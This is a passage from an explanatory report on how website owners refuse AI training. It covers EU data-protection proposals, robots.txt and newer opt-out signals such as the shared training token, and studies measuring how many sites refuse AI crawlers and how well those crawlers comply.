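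The Council, which represents the member states, rejected the article in its April 2026 draft, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported the decision as final. The Irish presidency brought the idea back in the autumn, and on 21 October the Council agreed a negotiating position that includes it as Article 88bis. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that developers would not need consent, that the balancing test would still apply, and that the right to object under Article 21 would cover all AI processing whatever its legal basis.

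The Council's text has a narrower rule for sensitive information such as health data, which could appear in training data only if developers had not set out to collect it. A developer who found some would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The illustrator's post about her hand would be an example if a crawler collected it with the rest of the forum.

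Critics and supporters disagree about the package's main provision, which would write legitimate interest into law for AI training. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it a "digital expropriation" and says companies would automatically win the balancing test, even for people who were never their customers and for data from decades ago. EDRi had worried in March that the Commission's version could create a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is lawful. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, counts the provision among the package's gains.

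noyb's reading seems too strong if Article 88bis still refers to the ordinary ground, since that ground includes the balancing. But the worry behind it is reasonable. Companies already rely on legitimate interest, so a provision that merely repeated this would change little, and a court might conclude that lawmakers meant to change something. The objection right also looks weaker than in the Commission's version. Article 21 lets a company refuse an objection for compelling reasons, and noyb points out that it would apply even if the new text did not mention it.

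According to noyb, Germany backed the text, but *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany voted against it, along with Austria and Estonia. If Germany did vote no, it was not seeking more privacy. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) describes the German government as the one pushing hardest for looser rules, including exemptions from the GDPR for some companies. The objections to the AI article came from Spain, which wanted companies to justify using real people's data, and from Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia, which did not want the GDPR to single out one technology.

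None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and only then can it negotiate with the Council and the Commission. One of its two lead negotiators, the social democrat Marina Kaljurand, says she will not compromise on data protection. The other, the conservative Aura Salla, thinks Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows more use of data. They have more than 1,500 amendments to work through.

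### Consent by way of business terms

A company can also try to get permission through a contract. In October 2026 Meta announced new terms for business accounts. *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (Ortutay and Ciobanu, 2026) reports that the terms authorised Meta to crawl, without payment, any website associated with such an account. *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) reports that the first version let Meta use the content to "train" its products. After an outcry, Meta removed that word and limited the uses to advertising and business products.

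If the illustrator sold prints through an Instagram business account linked to her portfolio, the first version would have covered every drawing on the site. She might have objected to the use of her personal data and blocked AI crawlers, but still agreed to this by keeping her account. Meta said the change would not alter how it uses crawlers, and that it only wanted accurate information about products for sale on other websites.

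Competition law stopped the change before privacy law did. On 28 October a Norwegian court suspended the terms at the request of 180 media companies, which argued that Meta was abusing a dominant position. Two days later Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation into whether the conditions were unfair. Meta moved the start from 30 October to 20 November and then postponed it indefinitely. EconoTimes' *Meta Pauses Proposed Terms for Websites Linked to Facebook Pages* (2026) reports no new date. The pause does not affect the advertising terms already in force, which let Meta crawl advertisers' sites, including for training, according to Southern (2026) in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*. An illustrator who has paid to promote a print may already have given Meta that permission without noticing.

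## How websites refuse: robots.txt, ai.txt and the shared training signal

An illustrator who wants European copyright law to keep her picture of a heron out of commercial training has to refuse in a form that software can read. Websites have mostly done this with robots.txt. Martijn Koster, a web engineer, proposed the file in 1994 because badly written crawlers were overloading servers, and crawler operators followed it by informal agreement for 28 years. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body that writes the internet's technical standards, made it a formal standard, RFC 9309, in September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT was released.

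### What a crawler reads

If the illustrator's hosting service lets her edit the file, it might look like this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /clients/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
Allow: /lessons/
```

A crawler that respects robots.txt fetches the file before anything else on the site. It follows only the group of rules headed by its own name or, if there is none, the group headed by an asterisk. Each rule gives the beginning of the addresses it covers. "Disallow: /clients/" is a request to stay out of the folder where the illustrator shows unfinished drawings to customers, and "Disallow: /" covers the whole site, because every address on it begins with a slash.

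GPTBot is OpenAI's crawler for collecting training data. It follows only the group of rules addressed to it, so a careless edit there can undo an older rule. If the illustrator changed that group to "Disallow: /sketches/", GPTBot could enter /clients/ even though the asterisk group still bars other crawlers from it. When two rules match the same address, the longer one applies, so the last group leaves /lessons/ open and blocks the rest.

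That last group, Google-Extended, does not correspond to a separate crawler. Google fetches pages with its ordinary crawlers and consults the group only to decide whether it may use them to improve Gemini. Google introduced the name in 2023 in *An update on web publisher controls*, where it warned that publishers would face "increasing complexity" in managing different uses.

The other rules in robots.txt are about visits. RFC 9309 has no rule on what a crawler's operator may do with a page after fetching it. Its rules also don't control access, since any program can ignore them. Nottingham and Krishnan (2026), in *IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report*, therefore group robots.txt with terms of service as ways of stating a preference, and contrast both with active measures such as paywalls and blocking. They also describe a timing problem. A site owner's preference is visible when the crawler arrives,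 but the copy may later be used for several purposes, and a different company may train on it. A site owner who allowed Google's crawler in 2012 agreed to visits, presumably to gain readers, but had not been asked about training.

### Why a list of names falls short

The illustrator has to know the name of every developer's crawler to refuse training one crawler at a time. Any crawler she hasn't listed falls under the asterisk group, which on her site allows access to everything except /clients/. She can't refuse a crawler until she hears of it and adds its name, and by then it may have copied the rest of the site.

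Names also accumulate quickly, even within one company. Google's *Changelog*, which records updates to its crawling documentation, lists a new name for the NotebookLM tool in October 2025, two more names in November, one in January 2026 and another in March for AI agents that browse on a user's behalf. In July Google changed the NotebookLM name. On 23 November 2026 it documented a dozen more names that were already in use, because site owners kept asking about them. Few of these names relate to training, but a site owner who finds one in her server's records has to work that out herself.

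She could instead use robots.txt to block every crawler except those she chooses. This would block new training crawlers that obey the file from their first visit, but it would do the same to new search engines, web archives and university research crawlers, and people need to be able to find a portfolio. The approach also fails when one crawler collects pages for several purposes, as Google's does.

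Companies addressed this problem separately, so a site owner who wanted to refuse OpenAI, Google and Microsoft needed three methods. They had to list OpenAI's crawler by name, list a name for Google that belongs to no crawler, and tag individual pages for Microsoft. The Microsoft tags, NOCACHE and NOARCHIVE, already existed, but the company gave them new meanings in 2023 (*Announcing new options for webmasters to control usage of their content*). Martin Thomson, who co-edits the IETF's drafts on the subject, argues in *aipref update* for a common set of terms instead. If site owners can name the use they object to, they do not need to know every crawler, including those that nobody has built yet.

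### Files and lines that cover use

In 2023 Spawning, a start-up that had built a website where artists could search LAION's data for their own work, released a file called ai.txt. Site owners chose which kinds of material AI developers could use, such as text, images or code, and put the resulting file on their sites. Spawning intended developers' software to check the file when downloading a picture, not just when a crawler first found the page. This suits datasets that are lists of links, like LAION's, because a developer who downloaded from an old list in July would still find a refusal made in June. However, this worked only if the developer's software was built to check ai.txt, and most software wasn't.

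Others have since proposed different files under the same name. In 2025, Yuekang Li and colleagues published an ai.txt that is a small language for writing rules. A site owner can set different rules for different parts of a page and add instructions in ordinary prose for AI systems to interpret, so she might permit summaries but forbid changes to her text. This ai.txt can express much more than Spawning's, but the shared name is a handicap because a programmer who wants a crawler to support "ai.txt" has to choose which one.

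Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, kept to robots.txt. In September 2025 it introduced content signals, which go on one extra line:

```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

A third term, ai-input, covers feeding a page to a model to produce an answer, which includes grounding. An owner who leaves a term out expresses no preference about it. Cloudflare added the line above to the files of the 3.8 million domains whose owners let it manage their robots.txt. That line omits ai-input, so it expresses no preference about grounding. Cloudflare's terms also went to the IETF as a draft, *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025).

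Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which Reddit, Yahoo and other publishers backed in the same month, lets website owners offer licence terms instead of only allowing or refusing access. A line in robots.txt links to a separate file of terms, which can allow free use, ask for credit, or set a price for each crawl or for each answer that draws on the page. An associated collective can negotiate for its members. Developers who are willing to license content can accept these terms, an option that a simple refusal does not give them. RSL has less effect on developers who believe that fair use or a text and data mining exception already lets them train for free.

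Content signals and RSL each need a new kind of line in robots.txt, but Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, notes that Google's software drops lines it does not recognise. If an illustrator stated her wishes this way, Google's crawler would ignore them.

### The IETF's vocabulary

The IETF set up the AI Preferences working group in early 2025 to agree on terms that every crawler could use. One of its drafts defines the uses a site can allow or refuse, and another defines how to attach those choices to a page. The first draft grew out of a proposal by Open Future, a European policy group. Open Future reports in *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) that participants at a two-day meeting in July 2025 largely supported its approach but left some points open.

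More than a year later, Keller and Thomson (2026) still warn in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* that the text does not reflect a consensus. The September draft has three categories.

| Category | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI training | Using a work to change the weights of a generative model | Models used only for non-generative tasks |
| AI use | Giving a work to a generative model as input | Works that the user supplied directly; training |
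| Search | Selecting works and sending people to them, with links and short excerpts | Summaries |

The definition of training matters most to contributors, and it is narrower than the everyday meaning. A program that identifies birds does not generate anything, so a refusal of "AI training" would not stop researchers from using the heron drawing to build one. The illustrator might not mind. Her neighbour, whose face appears in the other drawing, has more reason to object, because the definition also excludes facial recognition tools like Clearview's.

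Search also takes precedence over the other categories. If the illustrator allowed search and refused training, a search company could still train a model on her pages as long as it used the model only to find and link to pages. This makes sense because modern search depends on such models, but it might surprise an owner who writes "no training".

For each category the outcome is "allowed", "disallowed" or "unknown", and a site that has stated nothing counts as unknown. Keller and Thomson take no position on what a developer should then do. Where two statements conflict, the more restrictive one applies unless a contract provides otherwise, so a platform's licensing deal with a developer could override the refusal on its pages. They also caution that a preference in robots.txt shows only that it came from the server, not whether it reflects the wishes of the author, the blogger or the hosting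 company. The draft does not require anyone to follow a preference.

Under one passage, a developer that distributes a trained model would pass on the preferences attached to the training material, or indicate which uses of the model are consistent with them. This would extend refusals further than any existing tool does, but the group has not decided whether to keep the passage.

*Indicating Preferences Regarding Content Usage* (Illyes and Thomson, 2025) sets out how to attach the preferences. Data Licenses, a website that tracks such schemes, gives the example "Content-Usage: train-ai=n". The owner can send that line with an individual file or put it in robots.txt. In robots.txt, it has the same problem as Cloudflare's line, because operators would have to update existing crawlers to read it.

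### One line for four companies

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, who works on standards at Anthropic, submitted a draft to the IETF that avoids the trouble with unfamiliar lines. He left the grammar of robots.txt alone and added a name. If the illustrator wanted to refuse training everywhere except on her drawing lessons, she would write:

```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /lessons/
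```

No crawler has this name, which Kelley calls a "policy token". A company that supports it would read the group as the owner's view on training, whichever crawler collected the page. The longer address rule takes precedence, as it does for crawlers, so the lessons stay available. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, Kelley wanted owners to be able to add a preference without repeating their existing rules.

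TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* points out that the line governs how content is used, not whether crawlers can access it. A crawler may still visit every page and copy it for search. If the illustrator is worried about the traffic crawlers cause, the line doesn't help her.

An asterisk group never counts as a training preference either. Many owners wrote such groups years ago to keep crawlers out of duplicate pages or slow parts of a site, so they shouldn't be read as opinions on AI. As a result, Sasson notes, no existing rule expresses the shared preference. Even an owner who has barred every known AI crawler has to add the new group for the shared signal to apply.

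Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support on the same day, and Kelley wrote to the working group that Anthropic was already building its own, but the companies promised different things.

| Company | What it promised | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To support the draft; work had begun | No date |
| Google | To treat a refusal as a block on Google-Extended, unless the site has a separate rule for that | Early 2027 |
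| Microsoft | To honour the preference as it crawls, with a separate choice about grounding | From 1 February 2027 |
| OpenAI | To honour the signal and keep its existing crawler controls | "In the coming months" |

OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the signal as covering "foundational generative AI training". Keller and Thomson's definition covers any change to a generative model's weights, including adjusting a finished model for a particular job. OpenAI may mean the same thing, and it has promised to give details when it starts using the signal.

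Microsoft's plan goes furthest and is also the most likely to surprise people. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) describes one setting for training and another for grounding, plus a middle option that allows grounding in Microsoft's own products but not in the grounding service it offers to others. A newspaper could therefore keep its articles out of Microsoft's models and still have the Copilot assistant cite them. Refusing grounding may make a site less visible in AI answers, but its ordinary Bing ranking will not change.

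The new settings replace NOARCHIVE and NOCACHE. From 15 December 2026 Microsoft will offer temporary grounding controls to eligible sites that use the old tags, and those controls expire on 30 September 2027. Owners who want to keep their restrictions have until 1 March 2027 to restate them in the new form. Some press accounts give the deadline as 1 February, the day Microsoft starts to read the new preferences. An illustrator who tagged her pages in 2023 and did not update them would find that her refusal had lapsed. British creators complained about this kind of repeated work.

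Meta has not committed to the signal. In a post on X, its spokesman Andy Stone endorsed the general idea of letting publishers state their wishes (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*). Site owners who want to refuse Meta still have to do so by name.

### Objections to the shared line

Alex Springer, technical lead at SPUR, a coalition of publishers that works on standards, objects that training remains permitted until an owner refuses. He is right about what will happen. None of the four companies has promised to leave out pages that lack the line, and an artist whose hosting service hides robots.txt cannot add it.

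It is less clear that a technical standard could have done otherwise. The IETF's term for a website's silence is "unknown", and what a developer may legally do in that case differs between the EU and Britain. The companies could have chosen to treat silence as refusal, but they would then have had to give up most of the web. Springer's complaint applies more to the opt-out rule itself than to the line of text that expresses it.

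Alissa Cooper, a former chair of the IETF who now runs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, is more troubled by what the line omits. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, points out that the working group has provisionally agreed most of a definition of search, and that Google and Microsoft control almost the whole search market. They could have let sites allow search but refuse training in one place, and did not. Meanwhile, the industry's attention has moved to inference, when a finished model answers questions, and the shared line does not cover it. Publishers lose visits when readers get a chatbot's summary instead, whether or not the model trained on their articles.

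The companies say in their defence that the working group has nearly settled what training means but is still arguing about grounding and similar uses. Google presents the line as a way to give sites the agreed part early. That seems a reasonable explanation for leaving out grounding, but it does not explain leaving out search, on which the group had made almost as much progress.

Google's interpretation of the line makes the gap worse. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes John Mueller of Google, who explains that a refusal will count as a block on Google-Extended if the site has no separate rule for it. But Google-Extended also controls whether Gemini's apps can look up a page and cite it (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Google-Extended*). A news site that adds the line to refuse training would also disappear from those apps' answers. It can get back in by allowing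 Google-Extended by name, but this permits training again because Google-Extended controls both uses.

The same three lines of text would thus have different effects at different companies. Microsoft would stop training on the site but could still cite it. Google would stop both training and citing in Gemini's apps, but AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI answers inside its search engine, would continue. Since June 2026, Google has been testing a different control for those answers in Search Console, its tool for site owners. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* reports that sites are included by default and that only some owners have the control so far.

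Google can reply that it did not invent this approach for the new signal, since Google-Extended has long covered both uses. Treating the shared line as a block also errs on the side of refusal. That is probably the better reading for the illustrator, who may want nothing to do with Gemini, but it gives a publisher that depends on visits more to lose by refusing.

Paul Bannister is chief strategy officer at Raptive, which sells advertising for independent websites. He called the signal "window dressing" because the companies have not promised to stop buying material from outside scrapers or using collections such as Common Crawl. An outside firm that has made no promise to obey the line could copy the illustrator's site and sell the copy to a developer whose own crawler never visited. The line also doesn't protect a copy of the heron on a fan's page.

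Nothing technical prevents a developer from checking for the new line before training on Common Crawl or a purchased dataset, which would close part of this gap. The Apertus team did something similar when it applied recent refusals to old crawls. The four have not said that they will check. Until they do, an owner who replaces a long list of crawler names in her robots.txt with the single line may have less protection, since crawlers that do not recognise the line would no longer be blocked. Bannister's advice amounts to adding the line to everything else, as "one other arrow" among about a thousand.

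Brewster Kahle, who founded the Internet Archive, fears instead that these files will bind people too tightly. In *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law*, a message to the working group's mailing list, he recalls a rule on the Library of Congress's website that did not reflect the library's policy. One man tried hard to get it removed and failed. Kahle concludes that standards writers should try to keep robots.txt out of the law and should not add AI features to it. His example is a good reason to doubt that every rule in the file reflects a considered decision, which matters if courts are to enforce it. But European law already makes some machine-readable refusals binding, so the working group can only influence how clear they are.

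Springer also objected to the procedure, calling it "the antithesis" of standards work for the companies to back a draft together before the IETF had reviewed it. Cooper explains that Kelley's document is an individual draft with no formal standing, that anyone can submit one, and that the IETF receives more than 1,000 a year. The working group had already adopted two drafts of its own, including one with a similar mechanism. It may adopt Kelley's, merge it into the others or do neither.

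The history of robots.txt is some defence, since crawler operators obeyed it for decades before the IETF wrote it down. But Koster proposed it as a courtesy and waited for others to take it up, whereas four of the largest AI developers announced the shared training signal on a single day. Cooper expects that the signal's official status may hardly matter if the developers support it and site owners add it. Publishers in the working group can still argue for changes, but millions of sites might already be using the signal by then.

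The early start also leaves the meaning of the line unsettled. Kelley's draft relies on the working group's definition of AI training, whose wording members are still discussing. If they widened it to include facial recognition, for example, the companies would have to decide whether sites that already had the line had refused that use too. The draft expires on 3 May 2027, three months after Microsoft plans to start acting on it.

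## How much is refused, and whether crawlers obey

Websites began refusing AI crawlers long before the shared training signal. OpenAI announced in August 2023 that GPTBot would respect robots.txt, and within a month about one in six reputable news sites had barred it. Researchers have counted such refusals several times since, but fewer have tested whether crawlers respect them.

### The rush of 2023 and 2024

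*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) was the first large count of restrictions on crawling. It examined about 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to three public training collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Roughly 4,000 were the largest suppliers, and the other 10,000 were a random sample. The researchers used old pages saved by the Internet Archive to track each domain's robots.txt and terms of service from 2016 to April 2024. They counted a domain's text as restricted if its robots.txt blocked the crawler of at least one of seven organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Common Crawl.

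The share of tokens in the three collections that were restricted rose from about 1 per cent in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7 per cent by April 2024. Among the largest suppliers it rose from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent, depending on the collection, and news sites changed most.

These figures overstate what any one developer would have lost, because a site that barred only one of the seven still counted as restricted. By obeying robots.txt, OpenAI would have lost 25.9 per cent of the tokens from C4's largest suppliers, Anthropic 13.3 per cent, Google's AI models 9.8 per cent and Meta 4.1 per cent. It is unlikely that so many owners objected to OpenAI but were happy with Meta, since OpenAI was better known and an owner has to list each crawler by name. Some owners also used the wrong name. On 4.5 per cent of sites, robots.txt barred "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", which Anthropic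 did not recognise as its own, but not ClaudeBot, the crawler it ran.

About 45 per cent of C4's tokens came from sites whose terms of service restricted crawling or AI use, while robots.txt restricted about 5 per cent. Longpre and colleagues found sites that banned crawling in their terms but had no robots.txt, and others with a strict robots.txt and no terms. Terms and robots.txt differ partly because terms can make distinctions that robots.txt can't, such as allowing only non-commercial use. Owners who tried to put such a condition into robots.txt often shut out university researchers as well.

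It is hard to say whether 5 or 45 per cent is closer to what owners wanted. Many of the terms were general bans on crawling or commercial reuse, and clauses that mention generative AI became common only in 2024. But if the EU's judges accept Szpunar's view that a reservation in a site's terms can be enough, some of the terms that account for the gap between the two figures could become legally binding.

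Longpre and colleagues forecast that robots.txt would restrict another 2 to 4 per cent of the tokens by April 2025. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, checked archived robots.txt files from more than 3,000 reputable news sites. The share that barred GPTBot barely changed, from 52.8 per cent in May 2024 to 52.5 per cent a year later, while the share that barred ClaudeBot rose from 6.5 to 42.2 per cent. Most of the change came from publishers that had already refused OpenAI and were now barring more crawlers.

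### Refusals in 2025 and 2026

More recent counts differ widely because they cover different kinds of site. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) uses robots.txt files from the million sites that Chrome users visit most. *State of Web Access 2026* (Zyte, 2026) covers 11,100 popular landing pages. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) covers a random sample of 600 young companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, 569 of which had rules that could be read. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) reports a crawl of 3.4 million sites in Germany, Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic.

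| Sites | Date | What counts as a refusal | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 most visited | September 2025 | GPTBot barred from the whole site | 25.2% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| One million most visited | September 2025 | GPTBot barred from the whole site | 10.6% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Popular landing pages | 2026 | An AI crawler barred by name | 12.7% | Zyte |
| Start-ups | October 2026 | A training crawler barred | 3.2% | Mehri and colleagues |
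| Czech sites | October 2026 | Any signal against AI training | 3.82% | Lawenda |
| German sites | October 2026 | Any signal against AI training | 0.70% | Lawenda |

Refusal is rare on ordinary sites and common on popular ones, especially those that sell writing. Zyte found that 64 per cent of newspapers bar at least one AI crawler by name, while Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that only 4 per cent of shopping sites bar GPTBot. Start-ups want people to find them, and only 3 of the 569 that Mehri and colleagues studied barred an AI search crawler. Of the 18 that refused training, 15 left every AI search crawler open. Mehri and colleagues have an interest in the subject because they run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, but they fixed their counting rules before collecting the data.

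Zyte, which sells web scraping services, also reports that nearly four in ten sites "effectively block" AI crawlers. That figure combines the 27.2 per cent that bar all bots with the 12.7 per cent that name an AI crawler. A rule against all bots keeps out AI crawlers that obey it, but as the designers of the shared training signal recognised, it is poor evidence of what the owner thinks about training.

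Many refusals are not the owner's decision either. Lawenda compared each file with the templates that web platforms write for their customers. In the Czech Republic, a single template from the online-shop platform Shoptet accounts for 78 per cent of all refusals. Without it, the national refusal rate would fall from 3.82 to 0.84 per cent. The template includes a line that allows crawling for search but not for training, which shopkeepers can change in their settings. The line appeared on nearly all of a small sample of shops between August and September 2026, apparently through one software update.

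Few site owners change their platform's default setting on AI training. Between 60 and 95 per cent of sites carry a refusal on platforms that refuse by default, compared with at most 2.1 per cent on platforms where the owner has to switch it on. Lawenda calls the result "delegated consent". A Czech illustrator who sells prints through Shoptet may have refused AI training without knowing it, while one on another platform may have unknowingly left her shop open to it.

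A refusal that the owner did not choose is a weaker expression of her wishes, and Lawenda notes that its legal status as a reservation of rights is unsettled. But it is easier to undo than a permission she never noticed.

Another problem with counts that start from Common Crawl's archive is that they tend to leave out sites that bar its crawler, because Common Crawl obeys robots.txt. Lawenda checked this against a random sample of 10,000 domains from Slovakia's national registry. Of those that responded, 4.30 per cent refused, compared with 2.94 per cent on the list drawn from Common Crawl, so the list missed about a third of the refusals.

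### Whether crawlers obey

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* tested whether crawlers obey by setting up a website with a robots.txt file that barred them. The training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl all visited and obeyed. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, fetched the file and ignored it. Other crawlers never visited, so their behaviour remained unknown.

This kind of test doesn't work for Google-Extended or the shared training signal, because neither restricts which pages a crawler may fetch. A site owner's server logs can show that a crawler fetched a page it was told not to, but not whether a company trained on a page it was allowed to fetch. As site owners shift from refusing access to refusing use, outsiders will find it harder to check whether developers comply.

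Kim and colleagues ran a more demanding experiment in 2025. According to Mehri and colleagues, they changed the robots.txt files on their own servers and recorded how often bots that identified themselves fetched the file and obeyed it. One version asked bots to wait between requests, another to keep to one part of the site, and the strictest to stay out altogether. For each version, the researchers could measure compliance as the share of a bot's requests that followed the rule. Under the total ban, only requests for robots.txt itself counted as compliant.

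Compliance differed between types of bot and fell as the rules became stricter. One likely reason is that a crawler can wait between requests and still get every page, but gets none if it obeys a total ban. The way compliance was measured may also contribute, because a slow crawler that has never read robots.txt will appear to obey a rule about waiting, whereas a crawler that is collecting pages can't obey a total ban by accident. Some of the bots that seemed to obey the milder rules may therefore not have been following them.

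Crawler names are also unreliable. Hutiri and colleagues note that malicious bots get round robots.txt by posing as bots with wider access, so some visits under a well-known crawler's name may come from somebody else. If a company publishes the internet addresses its crawlers use, site owners can tell them from impostors. *Somesite* found that OpenAI and Meta published these addresses at the time of its study, but Anthropic and ByteDance did not.

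The share of a crawler's requests that are for robots.txt is a simpler measure, but it does not show whether the crawler obeys the file, except under a total ban. An obedient crawler might read the file once, remember it and then fetch 10,000 permitted pages, so that only about 0.01 per cent of its requests are for robots.txt. A disobedient one might read the file before every page and fetch the page regardless, which gives 50 per cent. A crawler that never fetches the file cannot be following it, but fetching it, as Bytespider did, does not prove obedience.

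The most widely quoted figures come from TollBit, a company that charges AI bots for access to publishers' sites. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26 per cent of AI bot requests went against robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times an earlier figure of 3.3 per cent. By the last quarter of that year the share was 30 per cent, according to Digiday.

TollBit has a commercial interest in showing that robots.txt fails, and its data come from publishers' sites, which refuse far more than others. At least part of the rise can also be explained by publishers closing more pages, without any change in how crawlers behave. Suppose a crawler ignores robots.txt and visits pages at random. If 10 per cent of pages are closed to it, 10 per cent of its requests break a rule. If publishers raise the closed share to 25 per cent, 25 per cent of its requests do. To separate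 this effect from a change in crawlers' behaviour, one would need to know how the share of closed pages changed over the same period.

The figures also mix crawlers that collect training data with programs that fetch a single page because a chatbot user asked about it. Companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies to these user-triggered fetchers. According to PPC Land, OpenAI and Perplexity hold that it may not, because a person started the visit, and in December 2025 OpenAI removed from its documentation a promise that its user-triggered fetcher would comply. Google says in its documentation that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file. Anthropic says all three of its bots respect it. TollBit found that 15 per cent of user-triggered fetchers in Europe reached disallowed pages in the first half of 2026.

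This matters less for training than the headline figures suggest, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that a page fetched for a chatbot user can become part of the conversation, and some companies train on conversations. If an owner bars GPTBot but not the program that fetches pages for ChatGPT users, her text may still end up in training data.

The evidence suggests that large developers' own training crawlers mostly obeyed robots.txt when researchers tested them, and that many other bots did not. An illustrator who bars GPTBot can reasonably expect it to stay away, but she has little reason to expect the same of every company that wants her pictures.

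### What obeying refusals does to the data

If reliable sites refuse AI crawlers and unreliable ones do not, a developer who obeys every refusal may be left with worse text. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested whether reliable sites refuse more often, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news sources for accuracy and bias, to compare 3,299 reputable news sites with 672 misinformation sites. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0 per cent of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler completely, against 9.1 per cent of the misinformation ones. The reputable sites named an average of 15.5 AI crawlers, and the misinformation sites fewer than one.

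To see how this could shift a training corpus, suppose every site in the study supplies the same amount of text. Before any refusals, misinformation makes up 672 of 3,971 shares, or 16.9 per cent. The table shows what is left if a developer drops every site that has refused, under three readings of "refused". The rows for single crawlers apply the May 2025 refusal rates to the sites that had a robots.txt file.

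| Which refusals the developer obeys | Reputable sites left | Misinformation sites left | Misinformation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,299 | 672 | 16.9% |
| Those naming Google-Extended | 1,910 | 657 | 25.6% |
| Those naming GPTBot | 1,629 | 648 | 28.5% |
| Those naming any AI crawler | 1,391 | 627 | 31.1% |

Obeying every refusal slightly reduces the amount of misinformation but nearly doubles its share, because it removes 1,908 reputable sites and only 45 others.

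In the last row, a site that refuses one AI crawler counts as refusing them all, though sites often refuse only some. A developer that obeys only the rules addressed to its own crawler keeps more of the reputable sites, as the row for Google-Extended shows. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti list newspapers, including the *Wall Street Journal*, *The Times* and *Le Monde*, that bar other AI crawlers but admit OpenAI's because they have licensed their articles to it. A refusal aimed at one company does not keep a work away from the others, and Hutiri and colleagues observe that a rights holder cannot opt out of every AI system.

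Real collections are also far more varied than the example. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, a filtered collection of English web text, and found that the share of tokens from outlets rated highly for accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.26 per cent. This fall is in the direction expected from the example, and the highly rated outlets also refuse most, with 55.4 per cent barring GPTBot. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of refusals from that of other changes to the web over those five years, and these outlets were a tiny part of the collection to begin with.

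The same study also tested whether the text was becoming less educational. It used a model to rate how useful samples from every FineWeb release since 2015 would be for teaching. The share of text that passed the threshold rose from 8.3 per cent before 2022 to 9.7 per cent afterwards. So far, refusals have not led to a general decline in quality on this measure, though a passage can be well written and educational in tone but still wrong.

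The effect of refusals may take longer to appear because old copies remain. More than 20 per cent of the pre-2024 tokens in FineWeb's educational subset came from pages that their domains had closed to Common Crawl by August 2025. Developers who train on old crawls still have that text unless they apply new refusals to old data, as the Apertus team did. Longpre and colleagues expect refusals to push collections towards older text and away from news and forums.

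None of this is a strong reason to override a refusal. A developer who worries about misinformation can leave out all 672 misinformation sites. Filtering cannot replace the reporting that reputable sites withhold, but a developer can buy a licence for it, and some of it is still available in republished copies. The stronger worry is that if only the richest companies can afford to license reliable journalism, universities and small firms will train their models on what is free.

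### Other ways to withdraw

Contributors who doubt that crawlers will obey can put their pages behind a paywall. Longpre and colleagues found paywalls on 24.6 per cent of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text, compared with 1.6 per cent of a random sample. The figure shows how much valuable text is behind a paywall, but not how many owners put it there because of AI, since many of the paywalls are older than generative AI.

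Network blocking is closer to a direct response. A site's server, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, recognises a crawler and refuses to send the page. TollBit counted a 336 per cent rise in sites that blocked or redirected AI bots in the year to mid-2025, though it sells a product that does this. Since July 2025 Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers, which is much closer to a real choice than Shoptet's default.

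Blocking crawlers is stronger than using robots.txt because it doesn't depend on voluntary compliance, but *Somesite* found that the available blocking services missed some AI crawlers and couldn't stop Google or Meta from training on a site's content.

Network blocks also complicate the contrast between reputable and misinformation sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each site's home page under the name ClaudeBot, and 24.8 per cent of the reputable sites and 25.6 per cent of the misinformation sites refused. For "anthropic-ai", 18.0 per cent of the reputable sites blocked the request, compared with 10.2 per cent of the misinformation sites. Some unreliable sites therefore block crawlers without disallowing them in robots.txt, and for a crawler like ClaudeBot the real shift in the mix of reputable and misinformation sites may be smaller than the table suggests.

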